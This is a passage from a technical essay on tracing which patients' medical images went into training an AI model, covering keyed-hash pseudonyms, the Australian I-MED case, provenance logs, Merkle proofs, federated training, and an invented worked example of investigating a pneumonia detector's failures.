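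If a hospital's patient numbers have eight digits, there are 100 million possible numbers. At a billion hashes a second, a thief who has the training set can hash all of them in 0.1 seconds and use the results to reverse every pseudonym in the set. A stronger hash function than SHA-256 wouldn't help, because the weakness is the small number of possible inputs. The same attack works on dates of birth, phone numbers and short standard reports such as "Normal chest". HHS therefore treats a hash without a secret key as an identifying code, which Safe Harbor requires the hospital to remove.

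HMAC, a standard way of adding a secret key to a hash, stops the attack. The program hashes the patient number together with the key, then hashes the result with the key again. The same patient number and key always give the same pseudonym, so the woman's images stay together. A thief who knows all 100 million patient numbers still can't compute their pseudonyms without the key. Trying all of the roughly 10^77 possible values of a random 256-bit key, at a billion a second, would take some 10^60 years. A key such as the hospital's name could be guessed almost at once, so the guidelines call for a secret that is hard to guess. PPC Land's *European data regulators release updated pseudonymisation guidelines for 2025* lists HMAC-type codes among the methods the guidelines accept, along with encryption and a securely stored lookup table.

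With HMAC, anyone who has the key can repeat the exhaustive search and rebuild the whole table in under a second. The hospital therefore has to guard the key as carefully as it would guard a list of 60,000 names, and must not give it to the developer. Running the HMAC on the vendor's servers would defeat the purpose. So would an internal web page that returns the pseudonym for any number a staff member enters, unless the hospital limits who can use it and how often.

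In the United States, an HMAC pseudonym doesn't satisfy Safe Harbor's rule for re-identification codes because it is derived from the patient number. HHS allows such pseudonyms under expert determination if the hospital doesn't disclose the key. A hospital that prefers Safe Harbor can use random codes and a lookup table instead. The table takes more storage, and losing it destroys the link, but it keeps working after a merge if staff update it. With HMAC, the hospital has to keep the woman's retired number to recompute her old pseudonym.

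### Who should hold the key

Limiting who can turn a pseudonym back into a name protects the woman's privacy, but it also limits who can find her X-rays when she asks about them or wants them removed. A hospital has three realistic choices for the key once the export is complete.

| Choice | Can the woman get an answer? | What a thief would need | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroy the key | Usually not | Both sets of images, to match them by appearance | Nobody can undo it |
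| Leave it with the hospital | Yes, if the developer kept its list | The hospital's key and the developer's data | The hospital may lose it, or may not want to look |
| Give it to an independent custodian | Yes, if the hospital and developer cooperate | The custodian's key and the developer's data | Cost, and one target for many hospitals |

Once the key is destroyed, nobody can steal or misuse it. This suits public datasets, which anyone can download and nobody can recall. For a private export, it protects less than it seems to, because the hospital still has the original X-rays. An insider with access to both collections could match them by rib shape, or by shared file hashes if anyone kept them. Destroying the key therefore only slows a determined intruder, and it makes it harder for patients to find out whether their records were used.

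Leaving the key with the hospital costs little and adds little to what a thief could take there. But hospitals close, merge and replace their computer systems, and a model may still be in use afterwards. The hospital also has a conflict of interest, because if it exported the X-rays of someone who had opted out, it would be using the key to prove its own mistake.

An independent custodian avoids the conflict and can match patients across hospitals. German hospitals already have something close to this. *Traceable Research Data Sharing in a German Medical Data Integration Center* (Gierend, Waltemath and colleagues, 2023) describes centres that prepare hospital data for research. An independent trust centre allows identifying data and medical data to be processed separately. A custodian needs long-term funding, though, and one that serves many hospitals is a more valuable target for attackers,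 even if it holds no X-rays.

For a single hospital, I would leave the key where it is and store an encrypted copy elsewhere. For the invented detector, which involves three hospitals, a custodian is worth the money because no single hospital can find a patient who visited all three. In both cases, whoever holds the key should log every use and keep the key until the last model descended from the data is retired.

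### The scans that I-MED shared

An Australian case shows the effects of de-identification that satisfies the law. I-MED is the country's largest diagnostic imaging network, with 250 clinics and more than 6 million procedures a year. Between April 2020 and January 2022, it gave patient scans and reports to Annalise.ai, then a joint venture between I-MED and the AI company Harrison.ai, to develop diagnostic software. I-MED did not tell the patients or ask for their consent. The national privacy regulator, the OAIC, made inquiries after press reports in September 2024 and published the outcome in its *Report into preliminary inquiries of I-MED* on 31 July 2025.

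I-MED shared fewer than 30 million studies and a similar volume of reports with Annalise.ai. Before sending them, it separated the data from its main systems and scanned the records with text recognition software. It hashed patient numbers with one technique and names, addresses and phone numbers with another. It shifted dates at random within a set number of years, grouped unusual values into broad bands, and blacked out text in or near the outer edge of each image. The contract prohibited Annalise.ai from making patients identifiable or passing on the data. The process occasionally failed, and Annalise.ai reported receiving personal information in a very small number of cases. The companies deleted or de-identified that information.

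The commissioner, Carly Kind, concluded that the data were no longer personal information under Australian law. The privacy principles therefore no longer covered the data, and I-MED had not needed consent for this use. Kind closed the inquiries, but the decision was not an endorsement, and the regulator can still open an investigation.

I think the decision was reasonable under the legal test of how likely anyone is to identify a patient. OAIC's staff found no identifiable information in samples of the data, but the evidence was fairly thin on whether the hashes used a secret key, which the regulator did not publish. An Australian mobile number has eight digits after the initial 04, so a plain hash of one would take the same 0.1 seconds to reverse as the patient number above. If I-MED did use a key, patients would benefit from knowing whether it still exists, since that determines whether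 anyone could look up their scans.

Even a list of the shared scans wouldn't show which ones were used for training. Annalise.ai trained its chest X-ray tool on more than 800,000 images, according to InnovationAus' *Privacy regulator clears I-MED over consent-free sharing with AI startup*. If I-MED shared close to 30 million studies, the upper limit OAIC gives, the training images would be a small fraction of what it shared. They may not all have come from I-MED, either. A patient's chest X-ray could easily have been shared but not used to train the model.

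I-MED now publishes a list of projects that use de-identified data, *How We Use Technology to Improve Patient Care*. The list includes the work with Annalise.ai and a speech recognition model that I-MED trains on old dictation recordings, excluding any in which it finds patient details. Patients can learn from the list what kinds of data the company uses and why, but not whether it used theirs. According to I-MED's *Update on recent reports regarding Harrison.ai*, Harrison.ai now owns all of Annalise.ai, so any arrangement for tracing scans would have to keep working after the end of the joint venture.

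The European draft would have given the contract terms less weight than the technical steps. A European hospital would also have had to tell its patients who the recipient was.

### One provenance entry for one X-ray

Once a team has stable identifiers, it needs a common format for recording provenance. PROV, the World Wide Web Consortium's standard, represents provenance as a graph of entities, activities and agents. *Embedding data provenance into the Learning Health System to facilitate reproducible research* (Curcin, 2017) explains how to follow the graph's arrows from a result to the process that generated it, and then to the data that process used. FHIR, HL7's standard for exchanging health data, includes a Provenance record type that builds on PROV.

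The table below shows one FHIR entry for the woman's front view, at the moment her hospital de-identified it. All the values are invented.

| FHIR field | Value | Meaning in PROV |
|---|---|---|
| `target` | De-identified front view, code X7-20418, hash beginning 9f2c | The entity that the activity produced |
| `entity` | Front view in Hospital A's archive, number 55310872, hash beginning 41be | The entity that the activity used |
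| `activity` | Remove identifiers and black out text, program version 2.3 | The activity |
| `occurredDateTime` | 4 March 2025, 02:17 | When it happened |
| `recorded` | 4 March 2025, 02:18 | When the system wrote the entry |
| `agent` | Data engineer on duty, on behalf of Hospital A's imaging department | Who was responsible |
| `policy` | Hospital A's export procedure, version 3 | The rules they followed |
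| `authorization` | Approval 2025-014 for secondary use | Why they were allowed to do it |

The developer writes the next entry when it shrinks the image. The entry's `entity` is the code X7-20418, and its `target` is the training image in the manifest. Someone with both the hospital's and the developer's entries can trace the training image to the archive number, and from there to the woman. The developer has only its own entry, so it can trace the image only to the code. Because the hospital's entry contains both the archive number and the code, it is part of the key, and the hospital has to protect it accordingly.

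### The German data integration centre

Gierend and colleagues built one of the early systems to write such entries automatically for hospital data. They worked at the data integration centre of University Medicine Mannheim, where programs extract data from clinical systems, convert them and load them into research databases. Values can lose their history in these conversions. Their software library stores, for each data element, its source and destination, the conversion, the script version, the quality check and the people responsible. It can export this information in PROV or FHIR format.

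A test of the library used synthetic data, with 100,000 elements of each of seven kinds, such as systolic blood pressure, and produced 700,000 provenance records. Storing the provenance took between 0.0039 and 0.026 seconds per data element, and between 0.027 and 0.188 seconds per provenance record. Time per element grew almost in proportion to the amount of data. Automated tests covered more than 90% of the code. Adding the library to an existing program took three lines of code, plus one for each data element.

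At those speeds, creating one provenance record for each of the invented detector's 120,000 X-rays would take between about 54 minutes and 6.3 hours, which is little work compared with collecting the images. Large collections of health records would take much longer. At the per-element speeds, Foresight's 10 billion events would take one such machine between about 15 months and 8 years, though a team could divide the work among many machines.

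The test used only dummy data, so it shows that the library runs but not that it can handle duplicate patients or late corrections. The quality status was still a placeholder. The researchers were preparing a trial in a real environment and said they would assess its cost and complexity first. They also wanted to make the library ready for inspections, and linked it to MIRAPIE, a community project that aims to set minimum requirements for automatic provenance.

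HL7 is now drafting a guide called *AI Transparency on FHIR*, which includes a sample Provenance entry with a policy, times and agents. The sample appears to cover information that AI generates about a patient, rather than the records used to train a model. In October 2026, Tian and colleagues still described the step from tracing records to tracing models as unfinished, and said progress depends on whether the software that produces the data also records provenance. Even a complete chain of entries ends at the manifest, and the developer needs separate logs to connect that manifest to a training run.

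## Logging which records each training run used

A manifest lists the training examples for one model version, but it doesn't show that any training run read them. Developers can record what each run used at three levels of effort. The easiest is to save a manifest with each released model. The next is to add software that tracks dataset versions and the settings of every run. The most thorough is to log every use of every example. With a manifest and run tracking, developers can answer most questions from patients, hospitals and regulators. The full log is worth the extra effort mainly when a run uses some examples far more than others.

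### A manifest for each model version

The invented pneumonia detector's manifest has one row for each of its 120,000 X-rays. Each row contains the patient's pseudonym, the image's code, hashes of the de-identified copy and the training image, the label, and the image's role. At about 200 bytes a row, the file is about 24 megabytes.

The developer also has to tie the manifest to the right model, because people lose separate files or attach them to the wrong version. *Tribuo* (Pocock, 2021) describes a Java library from Oracle that avoids this by storing provenance inside the model. The library records the location and SHA-256 hash of the training data, the number of examples and the training settings. It doesn't list the examples, but a developer could store the manifest's hash in the model too.

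*Transparency-First Medical Language Models* recommends hashing other artifacts besides the training list, including the raw extract, the de-identified copy, the labels, the code and the checkpoints. Developers can then share hashes, event logs and summary statistics with outsiders without sharing patient data. The paper demonstrates this only on synthetic clinical notes.

A manifest can still list records that the training run never used. Suppose 6,000 of the detector's X-rays show pneumonia and 114,000 don't. To balance the two groups, the developer trains on all 6,000 pneumonia images in each epoch, plus a new random sample of 6,000 others. The chance that a given X-ray without pneumonia is never chosen in the 24 epochs behind the released version is (1 − 6,000/114,000)^24, or about 27%. About 31,000 X-rays would therefore be on the manifest but never used to train the released model,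 and the X-ray of the woman with the cough could easily be one of them.

### Tracking datasets and runs

When a developer logs a dataset, the open-source tool MLflow saves its name, its source, a short hash and, optionally, column types and summary statistics, according to MLflow's documentation. A tag marks the data as training, validation or test data.

MLflow's dataset hash doesn't always cover the data. For datasets logged as metadata only, MLflow hashes the name, source and column types, so replacing the images at the same address doesn't change the hash. For large evaluation sets, it hashes only a sample of rows. Databricks' *Log Inputs*, a reference page for the same tool, warns that the source may not reproduce the dataset if someone transformed the data before logging them. An MLflow entry could lead an investigator to the right folder without showing whether the woman's images were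 in it at the time.

DVC (Data Version Control) fills much of that gap. DVC's *Internal Directories and Files* explains that the tool hashes every file in a folder and writes a list of the hashes and file names, which serves as a manifest. If the file names contain the hospital's image codes, the developer can look up the woman's two images in any saved version. This fails if the developer has packed all the images into one large array, because DVC then treats them as a single file. DVC also uses MD5 by default, an old hash function for which people can construct two files with the same hash, so it detects accidental changes but not a swap that someone prepared in advance.

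Pina (2025) describes DLProv, a tool that links the steps from data preparation to testing in a PROV graph and can export the graph with the finished model. It is meant to answer 12 questions, including "Which data was used to train this model?" In a test on an image collection, the answer was the path to one file, `temp_cifar100/train.npz`. An engineer could use that path to find the training data, but a patient couldn't use it to check whether their record was included. If another tool has already tracked the data preparation record by record, DLProv can also copy in each record's identifier and note whether the record was for training or evaluation.

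Tracking of this kind adds little running time. In Pina's tests on two small image collections, DLProv added 0.5% to 1.4% and MLflow added 4.3% to 5.8%. In some early runs, training without any tracking took longer than training with DLProv, until the team assigned the jobs to fixed processor cores.

*AI Model Passport* (Kalokyri, Kalantzopoulos and colleagues, 2025) presents the most complete medical example, a tool built for ProCAncer-I, an EU prostate cancer project with more than 14,300 patients. The tool combines MLflow, DVC, the code-versioning tool Git and a storage system, and gives every script, dataset and output an MD5 hash. It is designed to log how staff anonymised each patient's record, who outlined the tumours, and how many years of experience they had. However, the description that accompanies a finished model covers the dataset as a whole.

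The passport also keeps details of only the model that the developers select, because Kalokyri and colleagues judged that storing every run would take too much space. It therefore does not include patients whose scans were used only in discarded experiments, even if those experiments helped the developers choose the final design. Kalokyri and colleagues call the tool open source, but only project members could get the code.

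### FG-Trac's five logs

Chen and colleagues built the most detailed system of the three kinds. Their software, FG-Trac, attaches to a training program and writes entries while it runs. It keeps five logs:

- The user mapping log gives each person a pseudonym. FG-Trac makes it with a plain SHA-256 hash, so a hospital would need to add a secret key.
- The training role log gives each example's role, such as training or validation.
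- The modality attention log is optional. For models that combine several kinds of data, it shows how much weight the model gave to each kind.
- The contribution score log holds influence scores, calculated at a few checkpoints.
- The training action log holds times, computing costs, model versions and the main events of the run.

Anyone who can edit these logs could delete the woman's entries before answering her. FG-Trac makes such changes detectable with a Merkle tree, which combines the hashes of many entries into one short code that changes if any entry changes.

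### How a Merkle tree works

Take a log with four entries. Entry 1 is for the woman's front view, and the other three are for other patients' images.

1. The program hashes each entry separately, which gives H1, H2, H3 and H4.
2. It joins H1 and H2 end to end and hashes the result to get H12. It does the same with H3 and H4 to get H34.
3. It joins H12 and H34 and hashes them to get the root.

The developer gives the root to someone outside the company. Later, the woman asks for proof that entry 1 is in the log. The developer sends her entry 1, H2 and H34. She hashes entry 1 to get H1, combines it with H2 to get H12, and combines that with H34 to get the root. If her result matches the root held outside the company, entry 1 is in the log and hasn't changed since the developer shared the root. If someone had changed her image's role from "training" to "test", H1 would be different, and so would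 H12 and the root.

She needed only two hashes and saw none of the other patients' entries. A single hash of the whole log would also reveal any change, but she would need the whole log to check it.

Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. A log of 120,000 entries needs a proof of 17 hashes, because 120,000 is between 2^16 (65,536) and 2^17 (131,072). At 32 bytes per hash, that is 544 bytes. A log of all 3.6 million uses of the detector's X-rays would need 22 hashes, or 704 bytes. If a level of the tree has an odd number of hashes, the program can use the last one twice, as in *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), a proposal for valuing training data.

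The proof gives the woman the hash of a neighbouring entry. If that entry were short and predictable, she could hash likely guesses until one matched. The developer can prevent this by adding a different random number to each entry before hashing it.

A patient who opted out wants to know whether her record is absent from the training manifest, but a Merkle tree is better at proving that an entry is present. The developer can prove absence by sorting the manifest by pseudonym and showing the two adjacent entries between which her pseudonym would fall. Someone also has to check once that the whole list is in order.

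### Querying the log

FG-Trac writes the root to a blockchain at intervals and keeps the logs in ordinary storage. A patient or auditor enters a pseudonym and an access key. The software finds every entry under that pseudonym, retrieves the hashes needed for the proofs, recomputes the root and compares it with the one on the blockchain. If the two match, it displays the entries. Otherwise it withholds them and warns of possible tampering.

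For one participant in an attention deficit disorder study, the query showed the person's role, the times of each event, the last epoch that used the record, and the model's weights for brain scans (0.53) and personal details (0.47). It also listed the pseudonyms of the people whose predictions this participant's data had supported most, who were in the same diagnostic group. A hospital would have to leave that list out, because it gives one patient clues to other patients' diagnoses.

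### FG-Trac's costs

Chen and colleagues tested FG-Trac on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small everyday photographs, and on two public sets of brain scans, ABIDE for autism and ADHD-200 for attention deficit disorder.

| | CIFAR-10 | ABIDE | ADHD-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 60,000 images | 871 people | 582 people |
| Accuracy without FG-Trac | 76.4% | 82.0% | 82.4% |
| Accuracy with FG-Trac | 76.2% | 82.0% | 82.7% |
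| Seconds per epoch without | 9.31 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| Seconds per epoch with | 9.47 | 1.31 | 0.83 |
| Size of the ledger | 1.2 GB | 1.07 GB | 0.48 GB |

Logging barely changed accuracy. Epochs took less than 2% longer on CIFAR-10, but 2.48 times as long on ABIDE and 2.93 times as long on ADHD-200. The slowdowns on the two medical datasets are less serious than they look, because those epochs originally lasted about half a second or less. The tests were small. They ran on one rented graphics processor, and the medical datasets covered fewer than 1,500 people in total. They show that the logging works, but not how it would perform on a hospital-sized dataset.

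In the two medical tests, the ledger grew faster than the number of people. ABIDE has about 1.5 times as many people as ADHD-200, but its ledger was 2.24 times as large, almost exactly the square of that ratio. The paper describes the growth as linear, but the figures fit a ledger that holds about 1.4 kilobytes for every pair of people. Each influence score relates two people, so the scores probably take up most of that space. At that rate, a ledger covering every pair of the detector's 120,000 X-rays would be about 20 terabytes. Developers who want to log which records each run used should leave the scores out and calculate them from saved checkpoints when needed.

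The CIFAR-10 ledger is a better guide to the overhead of logging use alone. It averages about 200 bytes per image per epoch, or 240 if FG-Trac logged only the 50,000 training images. The detector uses 120,000 X-rays in each of 30 epochs, so its log would take up between 720 and 864 megabytes, much less than the images themselves. Logging would add about 10 seconds to the whole run at the CIFAR-10 rate, or just under an hour at the rate per person in the brain-scan tests.

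For a very large model such as England's Foresight, logging each of the 10 billion training events would take 2 to 2.4 terabytes per epoch. Logging by patient instead would take 11 to 14 gigabytes and still show whether a given patient's records were used.

### When to log every use

If a program uses every image once per epoch, the full log adds little to the manifest. The developer already knows that the released version came from epoch 24, so the program trained it on each X-ray 24 times. The log is more useful when the program chooses images unevenly, as in the balanced sampling above, or when the developer corrects labels in the middle of a run.

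Saving the random seed takes less storage than logging every batch and preserves much of the same information. The seed is the number a program uses to generate its shuffles, and the same seed normally produces the same order. *OVIG* (2026), a method for checking outsourced training, saves the seed, the order of the data and the other settings so that a checker can rebuild every batch. With the manifest, the seed and the original code, the detector's developer could work out which batch held the woman's front view in epoch 17. The reconstruction may fail if a newer software version shuffles differently or if the run crashed and restarted. It also shows what the program should have done, whereas a log shows what the logging software observed.

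| Question | Manifest | Manifest and run tracking | Log of every use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is her X-ray on the training list for this version? | Yes or no | Yes or no | Yes or no |
| Which code, settings and starting model produced this version? | No answer | Full answer | Full answer, if the log includes them |
| Did the program read her X-ray? | Likely answer | Likely answer | Yes or no |
| In which epochs and batches? | No answer | Answer by reconstruction, with the seed | Full answer |
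| Cost for the invented detector | 24 megabytes | Perhaps 1% to 6% more training time | 720 to 864 megabytes, and up to an hour |

FG-Trac assumes that the logging software runs as intended. Chen and colleagues exclude operators who bypass or suppress it before the root reaches the blockchain, so the log is reliable evidence if the company is honest but may not be otherwise.

### Whether a blockchain adds anything

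A blockchain is a shared list of entries, copied across many computers, in which each block contains the hash of the one before it. Changing an old entry breaks every later link, and the other computers would reject the change. Chen and colleagues compare it to a public notary. They don't name the blockchain they used, which matters because a developer who controls all the computers can rewrite the whole chain.

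The developer can instead sign the root and deposit it with someone else. A time-stamping service can return a signed statement that the root existed at a given moment. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), on attacks that tamper with training data, suggests a Git repository, a blockchain or a Certificate Transparency log, which is a public, append-only list of website security certificates. Git is the weakest of these, because the owner of a repository can rewrite its history unless other people hold copies.

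A single third party could lose the root, close down or collude with the developer. Storing the same 32-byte root with all three hospitals and a time-stamping service largely solves this, since a forger would need the help of all four. For the invented detector, a blockchain would add fees and another system to maintain for very little extra protection. A blockchain makes more sense when many organisations must share a log and none trusts the others to keep it.

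Neither method shows that the entries were true when the developer wrote them. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* acknowledges that its own system protects records from later changes but doesn't prove that the training happened as described.

Neither method stops a developer from lodging two roots, one for a manifest that includes the woman and one for a manifest that doesn't, and later producing whichever is convenient. To prevent this, the technical documentation should give one manifest root for each model version, next to a hash of the model file. The developer should lodge the manifest's root before training starts and the log's root as soon as training ends. In *Poisoned Acoustics*, the training program also recomputes the dataset's root before loading any data and stops if the root has changed, which catches a changed label before it reaches the model.

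### Federated training

In federated training, each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own X-rays, which never leave the hospital, and sends the changed parameters to a central server. The server averages them and sends the result back for another round. Nobody holds a complete manifest, and neither FG-Trac nor the AI Model Passport supports federated training yet.

Tracing then needs two sets of entries. Each hospital keeps a manifest of its own images, and the server keeps a list of the hospitals whose changes went into each round. The woman's hospital can tell her that its copy of the model trained on her X-ray in round 12. It needs the server's list to tell her whether that copy's changes were used, because the server may have left the hospital out after a lost connection. *zkFL-Health* (2025) notes that real projects struggle to prove that the server neither excluded a hospital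 nor tampered with its contribution, and proposes using a blockchain to prove it. According to *PoCoFL* (2026), the server, in turn, can't check the quality of data it never sees.

Süwer, Klemm and colleagues (2026) compared 14 existing federated systems in *Multi-center End-to-End Medical Data Mining with FL-Net*. They judged that six could fully trace approvals, versions, participating hospitals and resulting models, seven could do so in part, and one could not do so at all. They did not assess whether the systems could trace individual patients.

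In the FL-Net system, each hospital logs the matching patients locally and the central platform receives only rounded counts. By default, FL-Net reports counts below 100 as zero. A hospital that contributed 23,417 patients would appear to have contributed 24,000. The rounding protects patients, but an auditor couldn't use the central figures to check that the hospitals' manifests add up or to notice that one person had withdrawn. FL-Net's designers have tested it on public datasets and plan a trial at 10 hospitals in nine countries.

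A Merkle tree suits this arrangement. Each hospital can build a tree over its own manifest and send only the root to the server, which can combine the three roots into one. With 40,000 X-rays at each hospital, the proof for one image would take 18 hashes, or 576 bytes, and no pseudonym would leave the hospital.

Federated training also keeps the patient's name, the images and the manifest in the same place, so a hospital can answer its own patients' questions without asking a vendor. But each hospital is then checking itself. *Toward Production-Ready Federated Learning in Healthcare* (2026) adds that spreading training across sites makes errors harder to trace and results harder to reproduce, and lists audit logs and records of each model's ancestry as essential.

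### Fine-tuning a bought model

Developers can buy or download a large general model, known as a foundation model, and fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller dataset of their own. Their manifest covers only that smaller dataset. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a thorough manifest of this kind, with a Merkle entry for each example that covers its source, licence and preparation, but the method doesn't extend to the data used to train the original model.

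If the detector had started from such a model, its developer could truthfully tell the woman that her X-rays weren't in the fine-tuning set, but not whether the supplier had trained on them, perhaps through a public collection. The developer should therefore answer "unknown" rather than "no". The manifest should record the starting model's name, version and parameter file hash so that someone can ask the supplier later.

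*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) presents a signed log of every update in a training run. Each entry contains fingerprints of the model before and after the update and hashes of the data used for it, so the log can show whether a given example was used. With logging, training a language model with 2 billion parameters took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. A hospital that buys a foundation model could ask for a log like this in the contract, but a supplier can't create one afterwards if it kept no records during training.

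Even with a log, the supplier could find the woman's X-ray only if it had kept the hash of the file it originally received.

### Continual updates

Suppose the developer updates the detector a year later with 20,000 new X-rays, none of them the woman's. The new manifest needs a row for each of them and a note that training started from version 1. To answer her, the developer checks the new manifest, follows the note to the old one and finds her record there.

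The note has to name the exact checkpoint. If the developer starts version 2 from the epoch 30 checkpoint instead of the released one, the last six epochs of the first run will affect version 2.

Some developers may want to update a model every night. Saving a full 24-megabyte manifest each time would take about 9 gigabytes a year, while saving only the additions would take 20 kilobytes a night for 100 new X-rays. If each hospital's copy also learns from that hospital's own patients, the three copies become different models, and each needs its own chain of manifests. An investigator looking into a missed pneumonia would then need to know the hospital and the date as well as the version number.

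A chain like this is complete only if the developer keeps the manifests of its oldest versions. If it deletes version 1's manifest on withdrawing that version from sale, it can no longer tell the woman whether any later version descends from a model trained on her X-rays.

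## Finding the records behind a fault

A developer can use a complete chain of manifests to find out which X-rays a model trained on, but not which of them caused a mistake. Suppose Hospital C, one of the three that supplied X-rays for the invented pneumonia detector, reports that the detector is missing pneumonias. Over six months its radiologists confirmed 80 cases, of which the detector missed 30. At the 15% miss rate in the developer's own tests, it would have missed about 12. (All these figures are invented.) The hospital should tell staff to stop relying on the detector without waiting for an explanation, but the developer needs one to repair it.

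### From the complaint to a suspect batch

The developer first establishes which model made the mistakes. Hospital C's operating log shows that version 1.2 read all 80 X-rays, and the hash of the installed file matches the one in the technical documentation. The developer then runs the 80 X-rays through its own copy of version 1.2. If that copy detected the pneumonias, the fault would lie in the hospital's installation, perhaps in a changed alarm threshold or a new scanner's file format, and the developer wouldn't need to search the training data. But the copy misses the same 30 pneumonias.

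Next, the hospital looks for a trait that separates the missed patients from the others. Listing what the 30 missed patients share isn't enough, because they might all be over 60 in a hospital where nearly every pneumonia patient is over 60. Hospital C looks up all 80 patients and finds that staff took 39 of the X-rays at the bedside with a portable machine. The detector missed 24 of those 39 (62%) and 6 of the other 41 (15%). That gap is more than four times the typical gap that chance alone would produce (one standard error), so it would be convincing even if the hospital had checked 20 other traits first.

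The developer's manifest has no column for portable machines, so the developer sends the image codes to the three hospitals, which match them to their archives and return the type of machine. Hospital C supplied 16,000 bedside X-rays. Only 2% of them are labelled "pneumonia", against about a third of the bedside X-rays from the other two hospitals. All the labels came from the same version of the labelling software.

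Hospital C's bedside patients might be healthier, so someone has to look at the images. Three radiologists reread a random 300 of the 16,000 images and find 90 wrong labels (30%, plus or minus about five points). All 90 are pneumonias labelled "no pneumonia", and all 90 reports use the abbreviation "PNA", which the software didn't recognise. A text search for "PNA", with reports that say "no PNA" removed by hand, finds 4,800 images with the same mistake.

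Software can help with the rereading. The method in *An automated method of identifying incorrectly labelled images* (2026) tracks the model's loss on each image, a measure of how wrong its answer is, across training epochs and picks out images for senior doctors to check. It was tested on 10,788 eye photographs, 648 of which had deliberately swapped labels. Hospital C's mistakes may be harder to catch this way, because a model that sees thousands of bedside pneumonias labelled "no pneumonia" can learn the mistake as a rule, and its loss on those images then falls. There are tools for other faults, such as the programs in *Deep learning models for radiography body-part classification and chest radiograph projection/orientation classification*, which check whether an image's tags give the right body part, view and rotation.

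### Retraining without the batch

The wrong labels look like the cause, but bedside X-rays are often poorer images, so the detector might miss pneumonias on them even with correct labels. To check, the developer retrains the detector without the 4,800 images and compares the two versions' AUCs. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with pneumonia than to a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

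One new run isn't enough, because the random seed changes the order of the images and therefore the finished model. Suppose the detector's AUC varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.004. The developer trains five models on all the images and five without the 4,800, and the average AUC rises by 0.015. The standard error of the difference is

0.004 × √(2/5) ≈ 0.0025

so the rise is about six standard errors (0.015 / 0.0025). Chance would almost never produce that.

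Real chest X-ray models can vary more between training runs. Zech, Forde and Littman (2019), in *Individual predictions matter*, retrained one such model 50 times on the same images in a different order each time. Its pneumonia AUC averaged 0.760 on 22,433 test images, and about 95% of the runs fell in a band 0.023 wide, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.006. With that spread, the detector's rise would be four standard errors. On a smaller test set of 792 images, the band was 0.054 wide, and the same rise would be less than two standard errors, too little to attribute it to the labels.

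Comparing a single training run before a data change with a single run after it can be badly misleading. *Cracks in Embeddings* (2026) reports fine-tuning four chest X-ray models again with three new seeds each. The standard deviation of the AUC across seeds ranged from 0.001 or less to 0.014. The least stable model scored 0.616 with its original seed and averaged 0.579 with the other three, a gap of 0.037 with no change in the data.

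Leaving images out also shortens training, because each epoch has fewer batches. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) gives this warning about its own removal tests on language models. The developer can control for this by training five more models without 4,800 randomly chosen, correctly labelled images. If the AUC of these models does not change, the wrong labels explain the rise.

If the same software also labelled the test images, Hospital C's bedside pneumonias count as healthy in the test, and a detector gets a better score for missing them. Radiologists should check those labels before the developer retrains anything. The developer should also count the missed pneumonias at the hospital's alarm threshold, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If every score fell by half, the AUC would stay the same, but the detector would miss many more patients at that threshold.

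### Correction or recall

Retraining without the 4,800 images identifies the cause, but the resulting model isn't the best replacement because it hasn't learned from those examples of pneumonia. The developer should correct the labels, train on all 120,000 images, test the result on new patients and release it as version 1.3 with its own manifest. The developer also has to warn every hospital that runs version 1.2 or any later version that started from its parameters.

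Whether to withdraw version 1.2 in the meantime depends on what happens after a miss. If a radiologist reads every X-ray within the hour, a warning not to use the detector on bedside images may be enough. If a low score sends an X-ray to the back of a queue until the next day, the developer should withdraw the detector, at least for bedside images. Withdrawing it completely would mean losing a detector that still catches 85% of the pneumonias on Hospital C's other X-rays. The 24 misses out of 39 are enough to justify restricting its use on bedside images, and the developer can do that weeks before the retraining finishes.

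### When one record can take the blame

A patient or a lawyer may want to know whether one person's X-rays caused the fault. Suppose that removing one patient's two images changes the AUC by 0.0001. That is generous, since two images' proportional share of the batch's effect would be about 0.000006. For the change to reach two standard errors, the standard error has to be 0.00005:

0.004 × √(2/n) = 0.00005, so n = 12,800

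The developer would need 12,800 runs with the patient's records and 12,800 without. At six hours a run, one machine would take more than 17 years. That many runs would give only about a 50% chance of detecting a real effect of that size, and an 80% chance would take about 25,000 runs per arm. For a 50% chance, the number of runs per arm is about 8 × (spread ÷ effect)², so an effect ten times smaller needs 100 times as many.

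A record's effect is easier to detect on a single prediction than on the overall AUC. Knolle and colleagues tested how patients' records affect their own later predictions, comparing 100 models trained with each patient's records to 100 trained without them. With that many models, a shift of about 0.3 standard deviations reaches two standard errors, and the same 200 models can be used to test every patient.

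If an investigator ran this test on all 60,000 of the detector's patients, a rule of two standard errors would flag about 2,700 of them by chance, even if none had caused the fault. The investigator should therefore have a separate reason to suspect a patient's record, such as evidence from the audit trail, or confirm the result with a fresh set of runs.

A missed pneumonia may not be traceable to any particular training record. A model trained on the same records in a different order might have caught it. Across the 50 training runs that Zech and colleagues compared, the gap between an X-ray's highest and lowest percentile rank for pneumonia among the test images averaged 45 points. One X-ray ranged from the 48th percentile to the 95th. Averaging the predictions of ten models cut the variation by nearly 70%, which would help such a patient more than removing any one record.

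The claim that a particular record caused a fault can be tested if someone names the record and the outcome in advance, the developer can repeat the training, and the effect isn't tiny compared with the variation between training runs. A large batch of wrong labels will often meet these conditions. One patient's record usually has too little effect on other people's diagnoses to meet them, though its effect on later predictions about that patient might be large enough.

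### Influence scores as a cheaper substitute

The ideal behind all influence scores is leave-one-out retraining, which compares models trained with and without a single example. Most methods estimate its result from gradients. An image's gradient has one number for each parameter, which is how fast the loss on that image would rise if that parameter increased.

Influence functions come from statistics. They estimate how far the parameters would move if one training image counted slightly more, and what that would do to the loss on another case:

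influence = g_case · H⁻¹ · g_train

Here g_case and g_train are the two gradients. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the training loss curves in each direction, and its inverse converts a gradient into a change in the parameters. H has one entry for every pair of parameters, so for a network with 11 million parameters it has 121 trillion entries. Practical versions approximate H or use only part of the network.

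TracIn drops H and follows the training instead. *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) gives the original form, which adds up a term for every training step that used the image. Developers rarely keep every step, so a common version adds up over saved checkpoints:

score = Σ over checkpoints of (learning rate × g_train · g_case)

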